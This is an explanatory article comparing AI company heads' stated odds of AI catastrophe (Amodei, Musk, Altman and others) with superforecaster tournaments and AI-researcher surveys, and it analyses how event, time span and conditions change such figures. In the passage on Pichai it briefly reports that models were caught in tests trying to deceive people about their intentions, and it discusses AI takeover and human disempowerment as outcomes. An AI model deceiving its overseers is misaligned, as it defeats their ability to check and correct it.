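# AI company leaders' stated probabilities of catastrophe compared with forecaster panels and researcher surveys

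## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe refers to

People who build, study or forecast artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes state, as a percentage, how likely they think AI is to end in disaster for humanity. These figures, informally called p(doom), vary widely. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Three years earlier, the median (middle-ranked) superforecaster in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 and introduces it in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

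Amodei's 25% is about 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but neither that ratio nor the difference of 24.6 percentage points means much yet. The superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would kill everyone, or all but 5,000 people, by 2100. Amodei was asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hates, and he replaced it with his own phrase. Axios reports no date or condition for his estimate.

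To interpret a stated probability of AI catastrophe, a reader needs to know which event it covers, over what time span, under what conditions, and whose belief it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might end civilisation, similarly treats extinction probabilities as informative when the time horizon, the assumptions about deployment, the evidence and the endpoint are clear. It warns that otherwise "apparent precision can obscure substantial differences between assessments".

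### What counts as doom

The term p(doom) apparently dates from 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. It remained in-group shorthand until 2023, when the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 brought the subject a wider audience. The term has never had a fixed meaning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it as the subjective probability that AI causes an "existentially catastrophic" outcome, and lists extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation as outcomes people may mean. Some users of the term also include nuclear war and climate change.

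These are separate events. Extinction is the death of all humans, or of nearly all where a study sets a threshold, as the XPT did with its 5,000 survivors. Disempowerment is a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its own future, and it could leave billions of people alive. Catastrophe means a very large harm short of extinction, and how large depends on the study: the XPT's organisers drew the line at the death of a tenth of the population. (Extinction also crosses that line, so nobody consistent can give extinction the higher number.)

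Like "doom", "existential catastrophe" has at least two definitions. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which doesn't require anyone to die. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, used a much narrower definition for a structured debate between people worried about AI and people who were not. It required extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning a world economy below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million, continuously, for at least a million years, starting before 2100. A large, comfortable human population permanently ruled by machines would not meet that definition but very likely would meet Ord's.

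People also disagree about what "doom" means in ordinary usage. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a poll on an online forum, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how most people use the word, but it is a bad sign that even people who seek out such polls disagree. A comment under the essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* illustrates the confusion this can cause. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob gives about 5%, meaning that AI kills everyone, though he thinks disempowerment is 95% likely. Their stated probabilities differ by 85 points, although their estimates for disempowerment differ by only about five.

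In 2023 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, gave separate probabilities for four events, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces. He gave 11% to most humans dying because of an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying for any reason within ten years of the building of powerful AI, 22% to an AI takeover, and 46% to humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within those ten years. If someone had asked him for a single p(doom), he could have honestly given any of these figures. None of the four events is extinction in the XPT's sense, since a few billion people could survive even if most humans died.

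News reports tend to omit these differences. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction and Amodei's 25% for things going badly as expressions of the same position, although it describes "doom" as a catch-all.

Nor does the larger percentage always go with the larger worry. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* writes out the standard relation for an event $E$ and a loss $L$ that is zero unless $E$ happens:

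$$E[L] = P(E)\,E[L \mid E]$$

In words, the expected loss is the probability of the event times the average loss if it happens. Suppose one person gives 25% to an accident that kills a million people, and another gives 0.38% to the death of all eight billion. The first expects 250,000 deaths and the second about 30 million. (Both cases are invented, and they count only people alive now. What a lost future is worth is a question of values that the formula leaves open.)

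### By when, and if what

The probability of a catastrophe rises with the length of the period it covers. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) makes this point about everyday AI products. The chance that one interaction with a system causes harm may be tiny, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during the year is much higher. Similarly, if the chance of catastrophe is $p$ in every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in $n$ years is $1-(1-p)^n$. A constant 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over a decade, 7% over 75 years and 63% over a thousand years.

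A constant risk of 0.38% a year adds up to about 25% over 75 years. The match with Amodei's 25% is a coincidence, because the superforecasters' 0.38% covers the whole period to 2100. But the calculation shows how differently a probability can be read when it is stated without a date.

People use p(doom) to refer to very different time spans. *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists death within five to ten years and death within 80 to 200 years among the current meanings, and notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any point in the indefinite future. In the debate that Rosenberg and colleagues organised, the sceptical group's median was well below 1% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and 30% for a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years. The two questions differ in both event and time span, so it isn't possible to say how much each accounts for the higher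 figure.

Other meanings on the essay's list contain an "if": the chance that we die shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), or shortly after superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). These are conditional probabilities, the chance of an event given that some stated condition holds. An unconditional probability is the chance all things considered, including the chance that the condition never comes about. Write $D$ for disaster and $A$ for the arrival of superintelligence by 2100, and the two fit together like this:

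$$P(D) = P(A)\,P(D \mid A) + P(\text{not }A)\,P(D \mid \text{not }A)$$

Two people could both put the risk of extinction at 20% if superintelligence arrives by 2100 and at almost zero if it doesn't. If one thinks arrival is 90% likely and the other 5%, their unconditional probabilities of extinction are 18% and 1%. The gap comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely superintelligence is to arrive by 2100, but a reader who saw only the unconditional figures could mistake it for a disagreement about how dangerous superintelligence is.

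In practice, speakers leave out the conditions attached to their probabilities. Someone who takes the arrival of very powerful AI for granted has little reason to mention it as a condition. Christiano's ten years start when somebody builds AI able to make human labour obsolete, so his figures have no calendar date unless the reader assumes one for that event. Speakers may also make unstated assumptions about safeguards, misuse or how governments will respond. A 25% probability that assumes we carry on as we are is a warning, which the speaker may hope will itself bring the number down, whereas a 25% probability that allows for everything people will do about the risk is a forecast.

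### A probability for something that has never happened

A stated probability of AI catastrophe is a subjective probability, which is a person's degree of belief given what they know. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the record of past fires, but AI has never caused human extinction, so there is no comparable record to use. Someone who gives AI extinction a 10% chance considers it about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten.

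A degree of belief should change with the evidence and has to obey the arithmetic above, but there is little else to constrain it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, contrasts cybercrime, where past cases partly anchor an estimate, with risks such as misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend), where the lack of historical base rates makes subjective estimates especially hard to calibrate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that there is no standard method for calculating a p(doom). Hinton told CNN that people who offer such numbers, presumably including himself, are "really just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

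Even the format of the question can greatly change the answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, the typical answer fell by about six orders of magnitude, from 5% to one in 15 million. The examples shown alongside the question may account for part of this. An employee of the institute thought the format probably affected the tournament's participants less, because they were more used to probabilities or had already formed views. That is probably right, but how much less is unknown.

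The outcome will not fully settle whose forecast was right, because a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 expects survival nine times out of ten, so neither survival nor extinction would prove them wrong. An outcome can still favour one forecaster over another, but here survival would be much weaker evidence than extinction. If two people give 25% and 0.38% to the same event, survival is only about 1.3 times as likely on the second view as on the first, so it would only slightly favour the lower estimate. Extinction would favour the higher estimate by 66 to 1, but nobody would be left to use that evidence.

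Observers can check probabilities against outcomes over a long run of forecasts. If someone gives 10% to each of a hundred different events and about ten of them happen, that person is well calibrated. Superforecasters earned their name this way. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, pioneered the study of such people, and their records are mostly on questions about politics and economics that resolve within about two years. It is unclear whether their skill extends to AI or to the year 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) themselves call existential risk a domain with "slow accuracy feedback". The tournament's numbers are therefore degrees of belief, not measurements, just as Amodei's is. Its peer-reviewed write-up is titled *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues,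 2025). More work went into the participants' estimates, which is a good reason to take them seriously.

### One person's number and a group's

A stated probability may be one person's belief or a summary of many people's beliefs. A remark is a figure someone gives in an interview or on stage, usually without a written definition of the event. In a survey, researchers ask many people the same written questions, and each person answers separately. In a tournament, forecasters compete for rewards on a fixed set of questions, and in the XPT they also explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. In a standing panel, researchers question the same people repeatedly over months or years to see how their views change.

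Unlike a single leader's remark, a forecaster panel or researcher survey produces many answers, which are usually summarized by the median (the middle answer) or the mean (the sum of the answers divided by their number). For p(doom), the two can differ widely. Suppose ten respondents answer 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 90%. The median is 2%, but the mean is 16%, higher than eight of the ten answers, because two respondents contribute 140 of the 160 total points. If the highest answer fell from 90% to 20%, the mean would fall to 9% and the median would stay at 2%.

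*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at effectively zero. When answers vary this much, neither the median nor the mean can be treated as the group's opinion. The median is the middle answer and doesn't reflect how high the most worried respondents' estimates are. The mean does, but it barely changes whether a sceptic says 1% or one in a million.

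Comparing one person's estimate with a group's median can make that person look more isolated than they are. A company head who said 25% would be far above the median of the ten invented respondents and also above their mean, but two of the ten would have given higher probabilities.

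## What the heads of AI companies have said in public

Readers usually see the leaders' odds as just a name and a percentage. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, puts Elon Musk's p(doom) at 10% to 20% and Amodei's at 10% to 25%, without specifying the event, year or conditions for either. The leaders' original remarks include some of that detail, though less than one would hope. Several company heads declined to give a figure when asked the same question.

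### Dario Amodei

Amodei's range of 10–25% dates from at least October 2023, when he gave it on the Logan Bartlett Show podcast as the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. The range covered three routes: a model going wrong by itself, people or states misusing a model, and AI provoking conflict between them. An engineered pandemic or a war could therefore count, even if no AI system had escaped human control and most people survived. He didn't specify a year or any conditions, or say how much of the range belonged to each route.

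In mid-2025 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* cited the same range as Amodei's p(doom), which it defined as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. It then said that the makers of AI see "a 1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5, chance" of AI wiping out the species. Axios kept the percentages but left out misuse by people and changed a catastrophe for civilisation to extinction.

In September 2025, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom) during a live conversation at the Axios AI+ DC Summit in Washington. Axios explains the term as the probability that AI goes wrong, "specifically that it destroys humanity". Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

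Those two figures add up to 100%, so taken literally they leave no room for a future that turns out fairly well or fairly badly, which surely deserves much of the probability. Perhaps "really, really badly" covers many outcomes that are merely bad. More likely, he was speaking loosely on stage and reducing the future to two outcomes. Either way, the 25% isn't a probability of extinction, and it may not refer to any single event. Axios sets it beside his earlier warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, but he didn't say in his answer whether an economic disaster of that sort would count.

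It is also unclear whether 25% meant that he had become more worried, since it is the top of his 2023 range. Axios notes that he had used 25% before, so he was probably repeating himself. By August 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) had quoted the 25% and explained "the future" as "our existence", a definition that he never gave.

Amodei has been more specific about the dangers than about their odds. Around the time of his November 2025 interview with Anderson Cooper on CBS's *60 Minutes*, he described the existential threat as AI becoming too autonomous and locking people out of their own systems, which is disempowerment rather than extinction (Rogelberg 2025, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*). In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling.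 A belief can be self-fulfilling only if people's choices affect the outcome, and he relied on the same idea when he stopped giving percentages later that year.

In June 2026 Amodei was apparently still using the old range. *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a third-party transcript of a Bloomberg interview with the journalist Emily Chang, comes with a summary according to which he "reaffirmed" a 10–25% chance of civilisational collapse and added that Anthropic's actions lower that probability more than they raise it. The passage follows a question about whether he sees parallels between himself and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb. The summary is weak evidence for his exact words, and it doesn't make clear whether Amodei or Chang brought up the numbers. If he did endorse the range, it had not moved in almost three years, despite huge changes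 in AI systems.

#### The CNN interview of September 2026

Three months later, Amodei gave no percentage when asked about the risk following the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, had put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Cooper, now interviewing Amodei for CNN, asked whether he shared that assessment and what probability he would assign, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI Could*. The question was unusually specific because it named both an outcome and a time frame.

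Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but he gave no number. Hindustan Times has the longest quotations from his answer. He argued that citing a 10% chance makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice", and that it is more illuminating to think of the future as forking into different paths. He said the chance of something going wrong is "very low" on the right paths but "could be even higher than that" on the wrong one, where "that" seems to mean the 10%. In his view, the right path requires the industry, and to some extent the world, to work together. He also warned against going too slowly, because then the wrong people would control the technology and the probability of things going wrong would again be very high.

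Amodei said he had earlier talked in terms of "unconditional probabilities" because it was easy. Two outlets punctuated his next words differently. In NDTV Profit's (2026) version, he was explaining what he used to mean: the old percentages were an easy way to express the thought that "there's some chance that things go wrong, but it's not all that high". Hindustan Times put a full stop before that thought, so it reads as his view in September 2026. That would be a new estimate in words, and a more optimistic one than the 25% he had given a year before.

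He stopped giving an unconditional probability of disaster, which depends on the probability $q$ that the world takes the right path. Suppose the chance of disaster is 2% on that path and 40% on the wrong one (both numbers are invented, since he gave neither). The unconditional probability is then about 10% if $q$ is 79%, and about 25% if $q$ is 39%. His old range is therefore compatible with his new way of talking, and we can't infer from the interview that he changed his mind about the danger.

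He has a good reason to avoid giving $q$. He runs one of the companies that will help to choose the path, so he may sensibly reply that he intends to influence the choice rather than predict it. Policymakers can also use the two conditional probabilities to see how much the choice matters, which they can't do with the single figure. With the invented numbers, getting onto the right path cuts the risk by a factor of 20.

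But people deciding how much to worry, and governments deciding how much to spend, still need $q$, because they have to know how likely the companies are to cooperate as well as what happens if they do. The paths are also loosely defined. If any future that ends badly must have involved a wrong path, then "the right path is safe" is true whatever happens and isn't a forecast. Amodei mentions cooperation and a pace that is neither too fast nor too slow, which gives the claim some content, but not enough for anyone to say in advance which path we are on.

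Amodei's public advice became more urgent in the same week that he stopped giving percentages. International Business Times reports that in an essay published that Saturday, he called on companies to slow the pace at which they improve AI and wrote that humanity could lose control of advanced systems altogether. He told CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "we need to slow down".

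### Elon Musk

Musk's figure is less well sourced than Amodei's. Axios reports that he put the risk that AI could destroy the world "as high as 20%". Senator Ted Cruz said Musk had told him the chance of AI destroying humanity was 10% to 20%, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). Cruz's account is secondhand, but it fits what journalists have reported elsewhere.

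*AI有20%的概率消灭人类* (2026), a Chinese-language report by Sina, says an interviewer from The Economist asked Musk in July 2026 whether the risk of killer robots bringing down human civilisation was still between 10% and 20%, and that Musk did not deny the danger. Because the interviewer supplied both the event and the range, Musk's response is a weaker commitment than stating a probability himself. The report's title, which means "AI has a 20% chance of wiping out humanity", gives only the top of the range, omits the robots, and replaces the fall of civilisation with human extinction.

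Musk has also talked about the risk without giving a number. In July 2025, after releasing the Grok 4 model, he said that "most likely it'll be good", and that even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", according to Axios. "Most likely good" is consistent with a risk of 1% or 40%. In a post on X, apparently from autumn 2026, he predicted that super-persuasive superintelligences would "one-shot" many people, possibly including him, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says superintelligent AI could ‘one-shot’ humans*. Here, being one-shotted means that an AI changes your mind or gets you to do what it wants in a single conversation. The post describes how people might lose control but gives no new information about his 10–20% estimate.

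When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right". Amodei had just stopped giving odds of catastrophe, so the reply doesn't show that the two agree on them.

### Sam Altman

Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has spoken publicly about AI ending the world but has not put a percentage on it. In 2015 he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*). In January 2023, at an event held by the newsletter StrictlyVC, he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us".

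*OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that a TMZ reporter asked Altman on Capitol Hill on 30 July 2026 for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. The question was about as clear as any put to a company head, since it named one event and used no jargon, though it set no deadline. Altman said the odds were "very low" and refused to give a number or a range. He said anyone willing to put an exact number on it must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future.

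"Very low" can't be converted to a percentage, because one person might use it for 3% and another for one in ten thousand. Altman's own usage doesn't clarify it. His "probably most likely" in 2015 literally means more than 50%, though he was presumably joking, at least in part.

In the Fortune interview that Shontell recorded on 11 September 2026, Altman called it "unacceptable" to run a risk of around 10% that AI kills everyone before the decade is out, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026) reports. Asked whether there was a 10% chance of extinction from AI, he gave no estimate of his own and said he didn't know how anyone could make one, according to Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable* (2026). He added that "whether it's 10 or eight or six", the companies have a tremendous responsibility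 and need to act so that they aren't taking any of those risks.

This is a statement about how much risk is tolerable. Altman thinks 6% would be too much, but he doesn't say whether he puts the true figure at 6%, 0.6% or something else. He came a little closer to an estimate when he added that OpenAI has not taken a 10% risk of that kind and would not do so. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that remark from the same interview, along with his view that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, poses no existential threat. Together, these remarks give his loose upper limit on the danger from what OpenAI has done so far. They don't cover what other companies do, or what OpenAI's later models may be able to do by the end of the decade.

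In the same interview he said that no lab has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the values and intentions people want them to have. He also said he expects that humans can keep control even as AI approaches superintelligence. The two views are compatible, but the second depends on alignment work that nobody has finished.

His "very low" doesn't cover everything he fears, either. On the *Figuring Out With Raj Shamani* podcast, he described two ways AI could go badly wrong, according to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*. One is disempowerment, in which people cede control of the future to far more capable systems, by accident or on purpose, and can't get it back. The other is tyranny, in which people use AI to dominate others and "one person or company or country gets way too powerful". He gave no odds for either, and neither requires AI to wipe out humanity,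 which is what the reporter on Capitol Hill had asked about.

### Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, discussed AI risk in 2025 on the podcast of Lex Fridman, who puts his own p(doom) at about 10%. Pichai said he was "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". The two statements are compatible because, as Axios reports his argument, humanity is more likely to rally to prevent the catastrophe as the risk gets higher.

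Pichai is distinguishing the risk if nobody responds from the risk that remains once people do. Suppose the underlying risk is 10% and a half-hearted response averts half of it, leaving 5%. If the underlying risk is instead 40%, and people are frightened enough to avert 95% of it, only 2% remains. With these invented numbers, the more dangerous technology has the safer outcome. Someone can therefore honestly call the underlying risk "pretty high" and still be optimistic about the risk that remains.

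The argument depends on people seeing the danger in time. It is stronger for a risk that first causes a series of smaller accidents than for one whose first unmistakable sign is the catastrophe itself, or one in which AI systems hide what they are doing. According to the same Axios column, engineers have repeatedly caught models trying to trick people about their intentions in tests, though catching them could be how the rallying starts. Pichai gave no figure for either quantity, so his remark can't be compared numerically with Amodei's. His reasoning is close to what Amodei told CNN, though. Both think the outcome depends on what people do, and Pichai seems more confident that people will do what is needed.

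Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, appeared on the same podcast in July 2025 and declined to give a p(doom), saying that a number would imply precision that isn't there. He said the risk was not zero and probably not negligible, which contradicts almost no one except people who put it at effectively zero. In September 2026, according to NDTV Profit, Hassabis also backed Amodei's proposals for slowing down. This suggests that he takes the danger seriously but doesn't indicate how large he thinks it is.

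Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief AI readiness officer, used a similar phrase. According to Royle, she told Fortune in August 2026 that the chance of AI wiping out humanity is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing. She isn't the head of the company, and her words shouldn't be attributed to Hassabis, although the two agree.

### Leaders who have said little

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rarely discusses the risk of an AI catastrophe. When asked about Musk's warnings in 2017, he called people who drum up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". In a July 2025 letter on what he calls personal superintelligence, he acknowledged that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. He gave no probability in either case.

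Yann LeCun's estimate of effectively zero appears in many lists, but it is a researcher's opinion, not evidence of what Zuckerberg thinks. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and has since left. He never ran the company, and he has spent years arguing with other researchers, speaking for himself.

The figures that Fortune and Axios quote include none from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, or from the head of any Chinese developer. Chinese companies build some of the strongest openly available models, so when journalists write that "the makers of AI" see a one-in-ten chance of disaster, they leave out a large share of the companies building it.

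### The extinction statement of 2023

The heads of the companies came closest to a common position on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. It said that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other risks to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Ibrahim signed. So did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, but Nadella did not. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, signed as head of a start-up. The best-known Chinese signatories were academics, including Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu. Pichai, Zuckerberg, LeCun and Musk did not sign, although two months earlier Musk had signed a different letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful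 systems.

The statement refers specifically to extinction, which makes it clearer about the event than almost anything the same people have said since. It gives no probability, deadline or condition, which is presumably one reason so many people could sign it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can reasonably want governments to make reducing the risk a priority, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of eight billion people dying amounts to eight million expected deaths. A signature therefore shows only that the signer thinks the probability isn't negligible.

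A missing signature is even weaker evidence of a leader's views. Musk gives one of the highest figures of any company head and didn't sign, while Altman signed and calls the odds "very low". If we judged by signatures alone, we would wrongly conclude that Altman is more worried than Musk.

### What the remarks are evidence of

A recorded interview is good evidence of what a person said and when. A newspaper quotation is nearly as good, though the placement of a full stop can occasionally affect its meaning. Paraphrases, summaries and reported conversations are weaker evidence, and they make up much of what circulates about Musk.

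None of these leaders has published how they arrived at a figure. Amodei's three routes to catastrophe are the nearest thing to a breakdown, but he didn't give them separate odds. All the percentages are multiples of five, as one would expect if they came from a general sense of alarm. They may still be informative, because these leaders see unreleased models and internal test results before outsiders do. But we can't check which evidence went into 25%, or whether new evidence would change it. Transcripts also can't settle the suspicion that grim odds are a form of marketing, because they don't reveal the speakers' motives.

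The other difficulty is that we only have figures from leaders who were willing to give them. Of the seven discussed here (Amodei, Musk, Altman, Pichai, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Nadella), only Amodei and Musk have given percentages. The midpoints of their ranges are 17.5% and 15%. Reporting that AI leaders put the risk at about 16% would be misleading, because that average covers only two of the seven.

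The public record would be the same whether the other five privately put the probability at 1%, or put it at 20% and kept quiet because it would upset investors. In the first case, the median of the seven would be 1% and the mean about 5%. In the second, the median would be 20% and the mean about 19%.

I lean towards thinking that the published numbers overstate what the leaders as a group believe. Those who worry more have more reason to raise the subject, and Altman, the one leader who refused to give a number but described its size, called it very low. This inference is weak because it relies partly on one man's description, and a leader with a high private estimate also has obvious reasons not to share it. Altman's objection that nobody can calculate such a number doesn't settle the matter, since an optimist or a pessimist could sincerely make it.

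The table shows what each leader's answer specified. "Missing" means that the statement, as reported, lacks that detail.

| Leader and occasion | Answer | Event | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, podcast, October 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, including misuse | Missing | Missing |
| Amodei, Axios summit, September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Missing | Missing |
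| Amodei, Bloomberg, June 2026 (from a summary) | 10–25% | Collapse of civilisation | Missing | Missing |
| Amodei, CNN, September 2026 | "Very low", or possibly above 10% | "Something going wrong" | Missing | Right path or wrong path |
| Musk, as Fortune lists him, September 2026 | 10–20% | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Musk, The Economist, July 2026 | Did not deny 10–20% | Killer robots bringing down civilisation | Missing | Missing |
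| Altman, Capitol Hill, July 2026 | "Very low" | AI wiping out humanity | Missing | Missing |
| Altman, Fortune, September 2026 | No estimate; 10% would be unacceptable | Everyone killed | End of the decade | Missing |
| Pichai, podcast, 2025 | Underlying risk "pretty high" | p(doom), undefined | Missing | Before humanity rallies |
| Hassabis, podcast, July 2025 | Not zero; no number | p(doom), undefined | Missing | Missing |
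| Zuckerberg and Nadella | No odds found | Missing | Missing | Missing |

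## Surveys of AI researchers

Thousands of AI researchers have answered written survey questions about the chance of an AI catastrophe. The main source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The median respondent gives a 5% or 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. That number is far better documented than any company leader's, because the leaders mostly gave their odds in conversation and few named an event or a date. But the survey result depends a good deal on how AI Impacts asks the question and who responds.

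### How the survey works

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading research venues, regardless of reputation, so invitees can range from famous professors to students with one co-authored paper. In 2016 and 2022, the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023, AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They collected about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. Those addresses produced 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Respondents could take $50 or have it donated to charity, because a pilot had shown that payment substantially raised the response rate. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.

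The software sends most questions to a random subset of respondents to keep the survey short. Two kinds of question mention extinction, and nearly every respondent answers one of each kind.

In the *impact question*, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist at some point. HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with "human extinction" as an example of the worst.

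Later in the survey, each respondent gets one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment. All three begin "What probability do you put on", and all three have the same outcome: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause and the deadline:

- The *general question* asks about "future AI advances" causing that outcome.
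- The *control question* asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it.
- The *100-year question* repeats the general question and adds "within the next 100 years".

In 2023, about half the respondents got the general question and about a quarter got each of the other two. Because assignment was random, the three groups should hold similar views on average. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is due to the wording.

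None of the three questions is about extinction alone. A respondent who expects humanity to survive under permanent machine rule should include that outcome in their answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her reply to critics of the method, Grace accepts that nobody knows how much of the stated probability is for literal extinction. She cites some evidence that the share is low, since several respondents wrote in about other disasters and, in her experience, AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. Newspapers that report the survey as giving "the chance of human extinction" therefore overstate what the respondents said.

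### The answers, and how the wording affects them

The first round included only the impact question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that round's median probabilities as 5% for the extremely bad outcome, 20% for an extremely good outcome, and 25% for one that is good on balance. The table shows the results of later rounds.

| Round | Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
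|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Impact (extremely bad) | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| 2022 | General | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2022 | Control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | Impact (extremely bad) | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| 2023 | General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2023 | 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2024 | General | Not given | 10% | 18.3% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. On the general question in 2023, the standard deviation (how widely answers spread around the mean) was 23 percentage points, which is larger than the mean.

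Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question left the median at 5%. The mean was 1.8 percentage points lower than on the general question, a difference that could be due to chance. The similar answers would make sense if the danger arrives with high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and HLMI arrives within decades, because nearly all the risk would then fall within the century. The 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047.

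But another result in the same survey makes that reading hard to rely on. AI Impacts asked a different random group when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every *task*, better and more cheaply than people. The two milestones are nearly the same, yet the combined forecast didn't give the occupation milestone a 50% chance until 2116, almost 70 years later than the task milestone. Anyone who took 2116 seriously should have given a noticeably lower estimate of the risk when the question was limited to 100 years. More likely, many respondents didn't work through any dates and answered 5% with or without a deadline because they felt that the risk was real but fairly small.

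The answers to the control question are stronger evidence of the same thing. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment. People could also use AI to build weapons, or a dictator could use it to rule forever. The probability of extinction or disempowerment through loss of control therefore can't be higher than the probability from AI advances overall. Yet the control question got a higher median (10% against 5%) and a higher mean (19.4% against 16.2%). The difference between the 2023 means is about 2.7 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between two groups this large), so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 answers differed in the same direction. Naming a specific way for things to go wrong apparently makes the outcome seem more likely, even though it logically narrows the question.

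A third inconsistency is between answers from largely the same people. Respondents answer the impact question on the assumption that HLMI will be built, which ought to raise the risk, and its worst category can include disasters milder than extinction or disempowerment. Its mean should therefore be at least as high as the general question's, but in 2023 it was 9.0%, a little over half as high. The most likely reason is that respondents to the impact question have to divide 100% between good and bad outcomes, whereas the general question covers only disaster. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the various questions as mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians but overstates the consistency of the means.

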